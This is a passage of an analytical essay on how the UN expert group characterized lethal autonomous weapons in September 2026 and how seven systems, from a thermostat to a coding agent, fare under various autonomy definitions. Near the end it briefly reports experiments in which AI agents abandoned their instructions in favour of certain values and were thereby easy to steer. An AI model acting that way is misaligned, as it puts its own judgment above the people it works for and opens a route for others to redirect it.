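Having a broad definition did not make the United States more willing to accept a treaty. It could adopt a broad definition at little risk because the definition served an internal review, with exemptions that the Pentagon wrote itself, and because it could oppose a treaty directly. At the UN, it preferred to identify characteristics of the weapons rather than negotiate a definition, as it argued in *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017). Self-interest can therefore explain the American position, but only if the theory is that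 states want to avoid rules and that narrow definitions are one of several ways to do so. This version of the theory is harder to refute because almost any definition is compatible with it.

Other cases suggest that interests aren't the whole explanation. Switzerland proposed a definition that includes weapons that replace a person even partly in tasks governed by the laws of war, which is broader than the American definition. Britain softened its position in 2018 after criticism at home, although its military interests had hardly changed. Russia's defence ministry counted remote-controlled vehicles as autonomous weapons. Its definition looks more like an equipment list than a bargaining position, which would probably have left those vehicles out.

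Refusing to define the weapons can serve opposite aims too. Britain refused in order to prevent a ban. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) reports that some delegations at that year's UN talks said the group could make progress without a definition, and pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't define nuclear weapons. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because governments rarely dispute whether a warhead is nuclear but do dispute whether a gun that has been on their ships for decades is autonomous.

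## The definition agreed at the United Nations in September 2026

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on the working definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The CCW is a treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, its parties took up LAWS in 2013 and began with informal meetings of experts. The formal GGE followed. In 2023 the parties asked it to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether that would be a treaty. The GGE works by consensus, so a single party can block a text.

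Countries could join the consensus without agreeing with the text. The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that they only had to be able to live with it, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the Dutch foreign minister's statement that 128 countries agreed to the deal. That is the convention's whole membership, so it includes governments that had argued against parts of the text all week.

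### What changed after December 2025

The definition is in paragraph 25 of the report that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026. The GGE calls it a "characterization". Pakistan's delegate explained that it only describes which systems the group is discussing, and that other paragraphs contain the prohibitions and rules. A weapon can therefore be a LAWS and still be legal. France added that the laws of war also apply to weapons outside the characterization.

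The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, contains the wording from nine months earlier. Sari quotes the new opening sentence in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The two versions compare as follows:

| Element | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | Weapons and technological components "operating together" |
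| Functions | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Deaths | Only in the label "lethal" and in subparagraph B | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Absence of people | No intervention by "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" |
| Subparagraph A | The system still counts if an operator sets the parameters of its targets | It still counts if people determine a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if they determine the specific target or specific group of targets |
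| Subparagraph B | The system still counts if a particular use kills nobody | Same rule |
| Subparagraph C | States may change the characterization later | Same rule |

The phrase "human being" came from the United States, whose delegate argued that "human" is an adjective. Most of the other changes took days of negotiation.

### Components "operating together"

A weapon system may be spread over several machines. For example, a drone might find a tank, a computer in a lorry might label it, and a launcher 30 kilometres away might fire. Mexico valued the phrase "functionally integrated" because it made clear that the parts did not have to be in one place. Russia also wanted to cover such systems but was willing to use other words. The United States said the phrase didn't work for its delegation, and Britain said it had no agreed meaning. Israel feared the phrase would extend the definition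 to sources of information that were not part of the weapon.

On 31 August, In den Bosch replaced the phrase with "operate together", which he considered a simpler way to express the same idea. Most delegations that commented could accept this, including Israel, which said the change addressed several of its concerns.

Sari doubts that the two phrases mean the same thing. Functional integration covered only components with a meaningful link to a weapon. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon system, because the battery can fire without the data. Under the new wording, one could argue that the station and the battery operate together.

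Networks are harder to deal with than weather stations. If an army links 20 sensors, 5 analysis programs and 10 launchers so that any sensor can pass a target through any program to any launcher, there are 20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000 possible chains. People may not know beforehand which one will attack a given target. Sari points out that which combination makes up the autonomous weapon can change with the circumstances. Since the characterization depends on capability, a sensor might count as a component merely because it could contribute to an attack.

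This could create a lot of legal work, because Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review new weapons. If every sensor in the network is part of a weapon system, a government might have to review equipment that is not a weapon by any ordinary standard. Sari doesn't think the breadth is necessarily a mistake, but finds it unclear whether the GGE intended this result.

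One possible reply is that the whole combination must have the capability and must include a weapon, so a weather station by itself is not a LAWS. That is correct, but a reviewer who starts from one launcher still has to decide how much of the network to include. Australia said it did not understand the draft as covering decision-support systems that only supply information to a LAWS, but the opening sentence contains no such exception. If Sari is right, the change Israel welcomed broadened the definition in the way Israel had worried about.

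### Capability, not design

A LAWS must be able to identify, select and engage a target. The American directive mentions only selecting and engaging. Norway called requiring all three functions a big concession, because identification had once been an alternative to the other two. South Africa wanted to require that a system "positively identify" its target. Norway objected that this would exclude weapons that identify targets badly, which are the ones that most need rules.

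Delegations also disagreed about whether the definition should depend on what a weapon can do or what its makers designed it to do. According to the United Nations transcript of the first morning, India and Israel preferred "designed to" over "can". Israel argued that earlier CCW protocols define weapons by their design, which reflects their intended use. That afternoon China proposed covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It was concerned about devices that light up or mark a battlefield, which could kill someone in extreme circumstances.

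In den Bosch replied that armies often use weapons for purposes other than the original one. His example was the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks. Norway added that design intent is hard to prove, and that makers design most weapons to have a physical effect, not specifically to kill people.

The redraft of 31 August dropped the word "can" and described components that "operate together to identify" a target. Ireland warned that readers could think "to" referred to the designers' intentions. Britain, the United States, Russia and Pakistan were among those who wanted "can" back, and the final text uses the more explicit "is capable of".

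Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch stated the understanding on which the GGE had worked. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, he said that neither a system's design purpose nor its primary function matters, and that the group had considered proposals of that kind but not adopted them. Turkey, the only delegation to respond, did not challenge this.

As a result, a manufacturer cannot take a weapon out of the definition by describing its purpose differently. The American directive, by contrast, classifies some weapons partly by how the Pentagon intends to use them. But capability also has borderline cases. A drone that can select targets once its operator changes a setting presumably already has that capability. A drone that would need a software update is a less clear case, since the maker might be able to send one overnight.

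### Loss of life

The GGE's mandate concerns *lethal* autonomous weapons, but the laws of war have no separate category for lethal weapons. They also protect civilians from injury and civilian property from damage. The December draft therefore left death out of its opening sentence and specified in subparagraph B that a LAWS is still a LAWS when it only injures people or damages objects.

Russia considered this too broad and wanted the opening sentence to include "causing death to a person", because otherwise the definition would cover attacks that only damaged infrastructure, which Russia thought lay outside the mandate. India insisted on "with lethal force" and was willing to delete subparagraph B in return. The United States, Israel, South Korea and Greece also wanted a reference to lethality.

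Panama asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon attacked a civilian who lost a limb but survived. Switzerland suggested "with force" as a compromise, and Brazil suggested "physical force". Belgium worried that a reference to lethal force would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. Norway objected that if a weapon had to kill somebody to be a LAWS, nobody could classify it until after it had fired. Norway thought "lethal" could at most describe a capacity.

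In den Bosch told delegates that the text needed a reference to lethal force to achieve consensus. The final phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", is closer to Russia's original request because it refers to a result. On its own, the phrase would cause the problem that Norway described. But In den Bosch also recorded that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement, so the system only has to be capable of an attack that kills.

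Under this reading, a missile that destroys an empty radar station is still a LAWS if it meets the other conditions, because it could have killed the crew. A drone that can only fire a net is probably not one, unless the net could bring down a helicopter with people on board. The new phrase excludes few of the weapons that armies are likely to build, since almost any explosive can kill. Russia and India valued the phrase as a statement of what the talks are about, and subparagraph B removed much of its practical effect.

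### Targets that people have determined

By the summer of 2026, the definition had an exclusion that was not in the December draft. Under this exclusion, a system is not a LAWS when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine its specific target. Norway and Brazil understood this as a way to leave out fire-and-forget missiles.

Turkey called the exclusion "dear to our heart". Israel argued that the essential question is who determines the target. In its view, once people have done so, they have made the critical judgment, and when the weapon carries it out is less important.

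The exclusion also covers a "specific group of targets", which drew more objections. Pakistan pointed out that soldiers usually determine groups by their characteristics. If "all vehicles of this type" were a specific group, the exclusion would cancel the rule that a system stays within the definition even when people set the characteristics of its targets. The Red Cross feared that "group of targets" could mean "tanks in general", and preferred "group of specific targets". In den Bosch answered that this wording would make the word "group" pointless, because people would then determine each member as a target.

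Norway illustrated its reading of the definition with two examples on 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript. An operator who chooses "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" has determined a specific group, because the tanks are together in space and time, so a weapon sent after the convoy would be outside the definition. A weapon sent after enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield would be inside it, because the operator has not determined a specific group, even if each combatant is highly individualized.

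Before the adoption, In den Bosch recorded a somewhat different understanding, that a specific group is one the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A category or class within which the system works out which objects to attack doesn't count. This settles Pakistan's main concern and resembles the American rule on "specific target groups", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) quotes. But the understanding doesn't mention closeness in space or time. A commander who names A, B and C seems to have determined the whole group personally, so Norway's scattered combatants would fall under the exclusion after all.

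Norway's reading also has the odd consequence that three weapons sent separately after A, B and C would all be outside the definition, while one weapon sent after all three would be inside it. Norway could argue that the single weapon has more to do without a person, such as deciding whom to look for first and when to give up. But that changes how the weapon searches, not who determined the targets.

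The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on capability because it depends on what people do in a particular attack. Suppose a munition can either find tanks by itself or fly to a tank that an officer has marked. If the officer marks a tank on Monday and lets the munition search on Tuesday, it is a LAWS only on Tuesday, although its hardware and software have not changed. A lawyer who reviews the munition before its first use would presumably have to treat it as a LAWS.

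### Time and circumstances

Brazil accepted that the definition should exclude fire-and-forget missiles, but it noticed that the exclusion could also cover other weapons, such as a loitering munition that receives a specific target and then searches for it for hours or days. Unlike a missile that flies for a few minutes, such a munition may strike long after the circumstances have changed, for example when the target vehicle has since parked outside a hospital. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

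The effect is easier to see in symbols. Let *C* mean that a system has the required capabilities, *D* that people have determined its specific target, and *K* that they have also determined the time and circumstances. The two versions are then:

- Without Brazil's addition: LAWS = *C* and not *D*
- With Brazil's addition: LAWS = *C* and not (*D* and *K*)

For the munition that searches for a day, *C* and *D* are true and *K* is false, so it is a LAWS only in the second version. The extra condition makes the exclusion harder to meet, so more weapons count as LAWS. This is why Turkey opposed the addition and Pakistan supported it. Nigeria objected that the addition could broaden the exclusion, apparently reading it as having the opposite effect.

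In den Bosch first tried the narrower phrase "and the moment of engagement". China replied that passively triggered weapons have existed since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know the exact moment of engagement in advance. The phrase would therefore bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. India made a similar point about cruise missiles. This objection is strong for a missile or torpedo fired at a known ship but weaker for a mine, because the soldiers who lay a mine usually haven't determined its specific target either, so they couldn't rely on any version of the exclusion.

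Britain proposed "circumstances of engagement" instead, and the United States proposed "the timing of the attack". Singapore thought nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack, because they include the weather and the enemy's behaviour. It suggested that people should only have to consider the *anticipated* circumstances. Brazil rejected this because the exclusion could then apply even if the real circumstances turned out completely unpredictable.

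On the last day, In den Bosch explained for the record what the exclusion meant. The explanation covered who had determined the targets but did not mention time or circumstances. On that understanding, the munition that searches for one vehicle for a day is not a LAWS.

India and Singapore had argued that time belongs in the report's practical measures, which include limits on how long a weapon may operate and over what area. But those measures apply only to LAWS. If a long search for a specific target falls outside the definition, they don't apply to it, and only the general laws of war do. Ireland warned of this loophole, explaining that an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer a weapon operates.

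### Weapons that change their own mission

The characterization does not require learning, so a weapon whose software never changes can be a LAWS. France and China had once included learning in their own characterizations. The report addresses self-modification separately, among several measures for keeping weapons under human judgment and control.

In the December draft, states "should" ensure that a LAWS cannot significantly modify its mission parameters "without human intervention including through real-time machine learning". A later draft limited this to weapons "active in an operational context". In den Bosch proposed in August to remove the limit, arguing that changes a system makes without approval are undesirable at any time.

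Turkey wanted the limit restored, arguing that a weapon needs some freedom to complete its mission or defend itself when an enemy jams its communications. As an alternative, it suggested letting a person authorize the later use of a modified system instead of approving every modification beforehand.

Under the revised draft of 3 September, the test was whether a change was "material". In den Bosch considered this term less ambiguous than "substantially", according to that day's United Nations transcript. The measure became paragraph 36(d) of the adopted report. Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that, in its reading, the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person has already authorized.

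Turkey's reading is reasonable for many cases. Suppose an officer authorizes a munition to search a square 20 kilometres on each side for two hours and attack one type of radar. If the munition swerves to avoid a missile, it has changed its route but not its mission. If it loses radio contact and extends the square to 30 kilometres on each side, the search area grows from 400 to 900 square kilometres, which is surely a material change.

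The answer is less clear if the munition learns during the flight to recognize radars from weaker signals. The area, time and type of target stay the same, but the munition may now attack objects it would previously have ignored. The December draft did not define "mission parameters". A neighbouring measure listed types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements as ways to limit an operation, but none of these clearly covers the threshold for recognizing a target. Turkey could argue that the munition stayed within its authorized parameters, while a government more concerned about learning could argue that the threshold is itself a parameter.

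Turkey also said that the report creates no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Turkey's reading of paragraph 36(d) doesn't bind other governments, but it suggests how a state that makes such weapons might apply the measure.

### The Red Cross's defence of the text

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defended the July draft as a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty. The ICRC called the draft's characterization "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. It argued that every later provision depends on the characterization, so a weapon left out of it would not be covered by any of them. Norway similarly argued that negotiators find it easier to narrow a broad definition later than to widen a narrow one.

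The final text went against this advice in one respect, by adding loss of life to the opening sentence. But the Red Cross got much of what it wanted on groups of targets, because under In den Bosch's understanding the definition still covers weapons that choose among "tanks in general".

Even in August, the Red Cross did not think the draft was enough for a treaty. It wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it had trouble imagining realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The December draft had included a restriction to military objects, but it was later removed.

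The Red Cross illustrated the second point with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. An army may be allowed to attack the bus while soldiers are using it, but an autonomous weapon given the bus as a target in the morning might not reach it until the afternoon, when the passengers are civilians. A tank's status does not change so easily. Brazil raised the same concern about time, but the Red Cross would address it by restricting the kind of target, which is easier to check than whether an operator determined the circumstances.

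### What the Review Conference decided

The GGE recommended that the convention's Review Conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. At a preparatory meeting in the week after the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. It argued that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not solve the remaining problems, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) took a position close to Austria's, arguing that the report understated the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

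The conference met from 16 to 20 November. It extended the GGE's drafting work to 2028 but did not agree to start negotiating a new protocol, as 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reported. It left the GGE to recommend whether the eventual text should be legally binding. Under subparagraph C, the experts can revise the characterization in the meantime. The GGE works by consensus, so the United States and Russia, which in November opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, could also block a recommendation for one.

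## Seven systems tested against the definitions

Paragraph 25 applies only to weapons, whereas Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent applies to anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, including a thermostat. An anti-personnel mine arguably meets paragraph 25 but is not an agent by their definition. The easiest way to compare the definitions is to apply them all to the same machines with the same settings.

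### How the systems work

A mechanical thermostat contains a strip of two metals, which bends as the temperature changes. When the room gets colder than the setting, the strip closes an electrical contact and the boiler starts. The householder chooses the setting.

An anti-personnel mine contains a fuse that sets off an explosive when someone steps on it. Soldiers decide where to lay the mine. After that it will explode under anyone, whether the next day or ten years later.

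The Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships against missiles, has a search radar and a tracking radar. In automatic mode it finds incoming objects, identifies threats among them, fires, and corrects its aim by tracking both its shells and the target. The crew decides when to use automatic mode and can stop the gun. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had defensive weapons with this kind of supervised mode in 2015.

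The Harpy is a small, uncrewed Israeli aircraft with a warhead and a radar receiver. People choose the area it searches and the list of radar signals it searches for, but not the individual radar it attacks.

A pilot flies a homing drone of the kind Ukraine uses and locks it on to a target. Software then steers the final approach, when jamming or a sudden turn by the target can make a human pilot miss. In tests run by Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the country's defence-technology cluster, drones had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target from over 500 metres away and finish the attack without the pilot. Six of the seven makers passed, according to První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026).

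A language-model coding agent receives a request, such as fixing a bug in a program. It edits files, runs tests, reads the results and tries again. The user decides what the agent should achieve and which commands it may run without asking.

The learning robot might be a mechanical arm at a table with some blocks and a drawer. It sets itself a task, such as stacking two blocks, scores its own attempts, and moves on when it stops improving. Researchers choose the objects within its reach and the rule it uses to pick tasks.

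### The verdicts

In the table, the Phalanx is in automatic mode and the coding agent has to ask before running each command. A system passes the operator test if nobody has to direct or supervise it while it works. "Disputed" means that reasonable readings of the definition give different answers, and "n/a" means that the test covers only weapons.

| System | Franklin and Graesser's agent | Russell and Norvig's learning | Removal of the operator | Goal autonomy | Self-government | Directive 3000.09 | Paragraph 25 |
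|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | n/a | n/a |
| Anti-personnel mine | No | No | Yes | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Phalanx | Yes | No | Disputed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harpy | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Homing drone | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed | n/a | n/a |
| Learning robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | n/a | n/a |

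No system passes every test that applies to it, and none clearly passes the test of self-government.

### The thermostat and the mine

Franklin and Graesser have in mind a loop in which a system's actions shape its later input. The thermostat counts as an agent because it keeps running and affects the temperature it will measure next. A mine also waits, senses and acts, but its only action destroys it, which ends its input rather than shaping it. The Harpy and the homing drone destroy themselves too, but they steer first, and every turn changes the signal or picture that reaches their sensors.

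The mine is therefore the only one of the seven that isn't an agent. That doesn't help anyone drafting a law on weapons, because such laws are meant to cover what the mine does. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with a toaster. Nobody controls either device after activation, and both depend on a simple mechanical switch. The mine's task makes it far more dangerous, which is one reason they ask which function a machine performs alone.

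But a definition based only on function includes the mine, because the mine attacks people whom no operator has chosen. To exclude it, the definition needs a condition about how the weapon works, for example that a pressure switch cannot "identify" or "select" anything. This is plausible for a switch, but less so for a sea mine that compares a ship's noise with stored recordings before it explodes, since the Harpy does much the same with radar signals. Neither the directive nor paragraph 25 specifies how sophisticated a trigger must be to count as identifying a target.

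The Pentagon's directive exempts mines by name, so the Pentagon doesn't have to decide whether they fit its definition of an autonomous weapon. At the UN talks, China's delegate treated passively triggered weapons as non-autonomous, but a government that thought a pressure switch could identify a target would disagree. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also exempt mines by name, since the CCW already has a separate protocol on them.

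### Weapons that choose targets but not goals

The Harpy passes both weapons tests because no person picks the radar it hits. It fails the test of goal autonomy because people wrote its list of signals before launch. It cannot add to the list, conclude that radars aren't worth attacking, or adopt another aim.

A realistic case helps to separate a weapon's goal from its choice of target. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes 29 situations in an imaginary war between two states, Alpha and Beta, and further situations in a civil war. The scenarios name no real weapons and contain no legal conclusions, so that officials can add their own systems and rules. Each lists ways to use an autonomous weapon and conditions that officials can make easier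 or harder.

In one scenario, Beta keeps moving a missile launcher and its radar around a crowded city. The radar switches on only briefly, Beta imitates civilian signals to hide it, and rooftop antennas may use overlapping frequencies. If Alpha sent a Harpy that dived on a rooftop antenna, the Harpy would have misidentified its target while still pursuing the goal its users gave it. The table's verdicts on the Harpy would be the same if it flew over an empty desert, where such a mistake would be much less likely to kill anyone.

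The Phalanx meets paragraph 25 because it could shoot down a crewed aircraft. Its usual targets are missiles with nobody on board, but paragraph 25 depends on what a system can do, not on its main purpose. Persi Paoli and colleagues include a similar case, in which a formation of fast drones approaches one of Alpha's airbases and Alpha may be unable to tell which are armed. They list autonomous interception as a possible use of a *lethal* autonomous weapon, although none of its targets has a crew. They also ask what debris and failed interceptions would do to people on the ground.

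Whether the Phalanx has removed the operator is disputed because its crew can still stop it, but only if they have enough time.

### Drones against a convoy

The homing drone fails both weapons tests because its pilot picks the target. Some descriptions of the Ukrainian trials obscure this. *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* ("AI drones find and destroy targets by themselves"; Шподарева, 2026) actually describes equipment for the final approach to a moving target. Brave1 stresses that the operator decides whether to activate the autonomous mode, but this doesn't distinguish the drone from a Harpy, which someone also decides to launch.

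In another UNIDIR scenario, Alpha detects a Beta convoy carrying munitions towards a mountain pass before dawn. People live along the road, and traders drive on it. The convoy will soon reach steep ground where Alpha can hardly see it from the air. In the hardest version, jamming cuts the data link.

Suppose Alpha sends homing drones. If a pilot has locked on to a truck when the jamming starts, the drone can finish the attack. It remains semi-autonomous under the directive and outside paragraph 25. If the jamming starts before the pilot locks on, the pilot cannot see the trucks to choose one, so the drone is useless. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that delay could make an attack "infeasible unless conducted with autonomous systems".

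Alpha would then have a strong reason to add a search mode to let the drone look for military trucks by itself. This would change three verdicts, because the drone would no longer need an operator and would meet both the directive's definition and paragraph 25. The drone might also attack a trader's lorry, one of the risks the scenario lists. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reports that software already helps drones navigate and recognize targets despite jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

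A scenario set on farmland is harder to classify. The convoy includes two armoured vehicles, two military trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles, one of which carries special munitions or air-defence parts. Alpha doesn't know which one, and the convoy sometimes mixes with civilian traffic. One option is to send an autonomous weapon to find and attack the vehicle with the special cargo.

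Under the December 2025 wording, which Persi Paoli and colleagues use, this weapon is a LAWS. The September wording excludes a weapon if people have determined a specific group of targets, and the GGE's chair gave a particular formation as an example of such a group. The convoy is a particular formation, so the weapon seems to fall outside that definition. But Alpha's forces may attack only vehicles that they have positively identified as military, and they haven't identified this one. Arguably, they have therefore determined only a category, "military vehicles in that convoy", and left the weapon to identify its members, in which case the weapon is a LAWS under the September wording too.

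The second reading is more sensible, because the weapon would be making the choice that people could not make. If the convoy had four commercial vehicles and the weapon could not tell them apart, it would hit the wrong one three times out of four. A definition that excluded this weapon would leave out a case where the measures for human judgment and control are badly needed.

### One change to the drone

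A different change to the drone would affect only one verdict. Suppose its makers leave out the search mode but let the software keep training itself during the approach. The software learns from its own pictures of the truck the pilot has marked, so that it can find the truck again after smoke hides it.

The drone now learns from its own experience, so it passes Russell and Norvig's test. The other six verdicts stay the same:

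- It was already an agent, because its steering affected what its camera saw.
- It still needs an operator, because the pilot flies it to the area and picks the truck.
- It still has no goal autonomy, because it learns how to follow the truck but not whether to attack it.
- It still does not govern itself, because it cannot consider whether the attack is justified.
- It is still semi-autonomous under the directive and outside paragraph 25, because learning plays no part in either definition and a person has selected the target.

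Learning could still make the drone more dangerous. If a similar truck is nearby when the smoke clears, the drone might learn the wrong truck's appearance and follow that one instead. The UN experts' measure on weapons that modify their own mission parameters applies only to LAWS, so it would not cover this drone. A government worried about learning would have to address it in its ordinary legal review of the weapon.

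### One change to the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent needs 40 commands to fix a fault. With the setting used in the table, the user has to approve all 40, so the agent fails the operator test. If the user turns approvals off, the same agent can finish the job alone and passes.

Turning off approvals changes none of the other verdicts. Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, an agent is still an agent when something blocks its actions, so the coding agent qualifies with approvals on or off. Turning them off lets the agent do more to pursue its goals, but doesn't affect where those goals come from or what the agent can learn. The weapons tests still don't apply.

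Three of the verdicts on the coding agent are disputed whatever its permissions. The verdict on learning is disputed because the agent can learn from an error message during a session, but its weights stay fixed. The verdicts on goal autonomy and self-government are disputed partly because agents in experiments by Saebo and colleagues abandoned their instructions in favor of certain values. Those values might count as the agents' own, but they also made the agents easy to steer.

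The learning robot's goal autonomy is disputed because it invents its tasks but not the rule for choosing among them. It fails the test of self-government because it cannot judge whether that rule is good.

Many permission settings require approval for some commands but not others. Suppose the coding agent may edit files and run tests without approval but has to ask before it deletes anything. If the twelfth command is a deletion and the user has gone to bed, the agent waits until morning. It fails the operator test on this job even if the other 39 commands need no approval. The same agent with the same permissions would pass on a job without deletions. So a company that wants to know whether a coding agent can work overnight has to check the permissions against the particular job.
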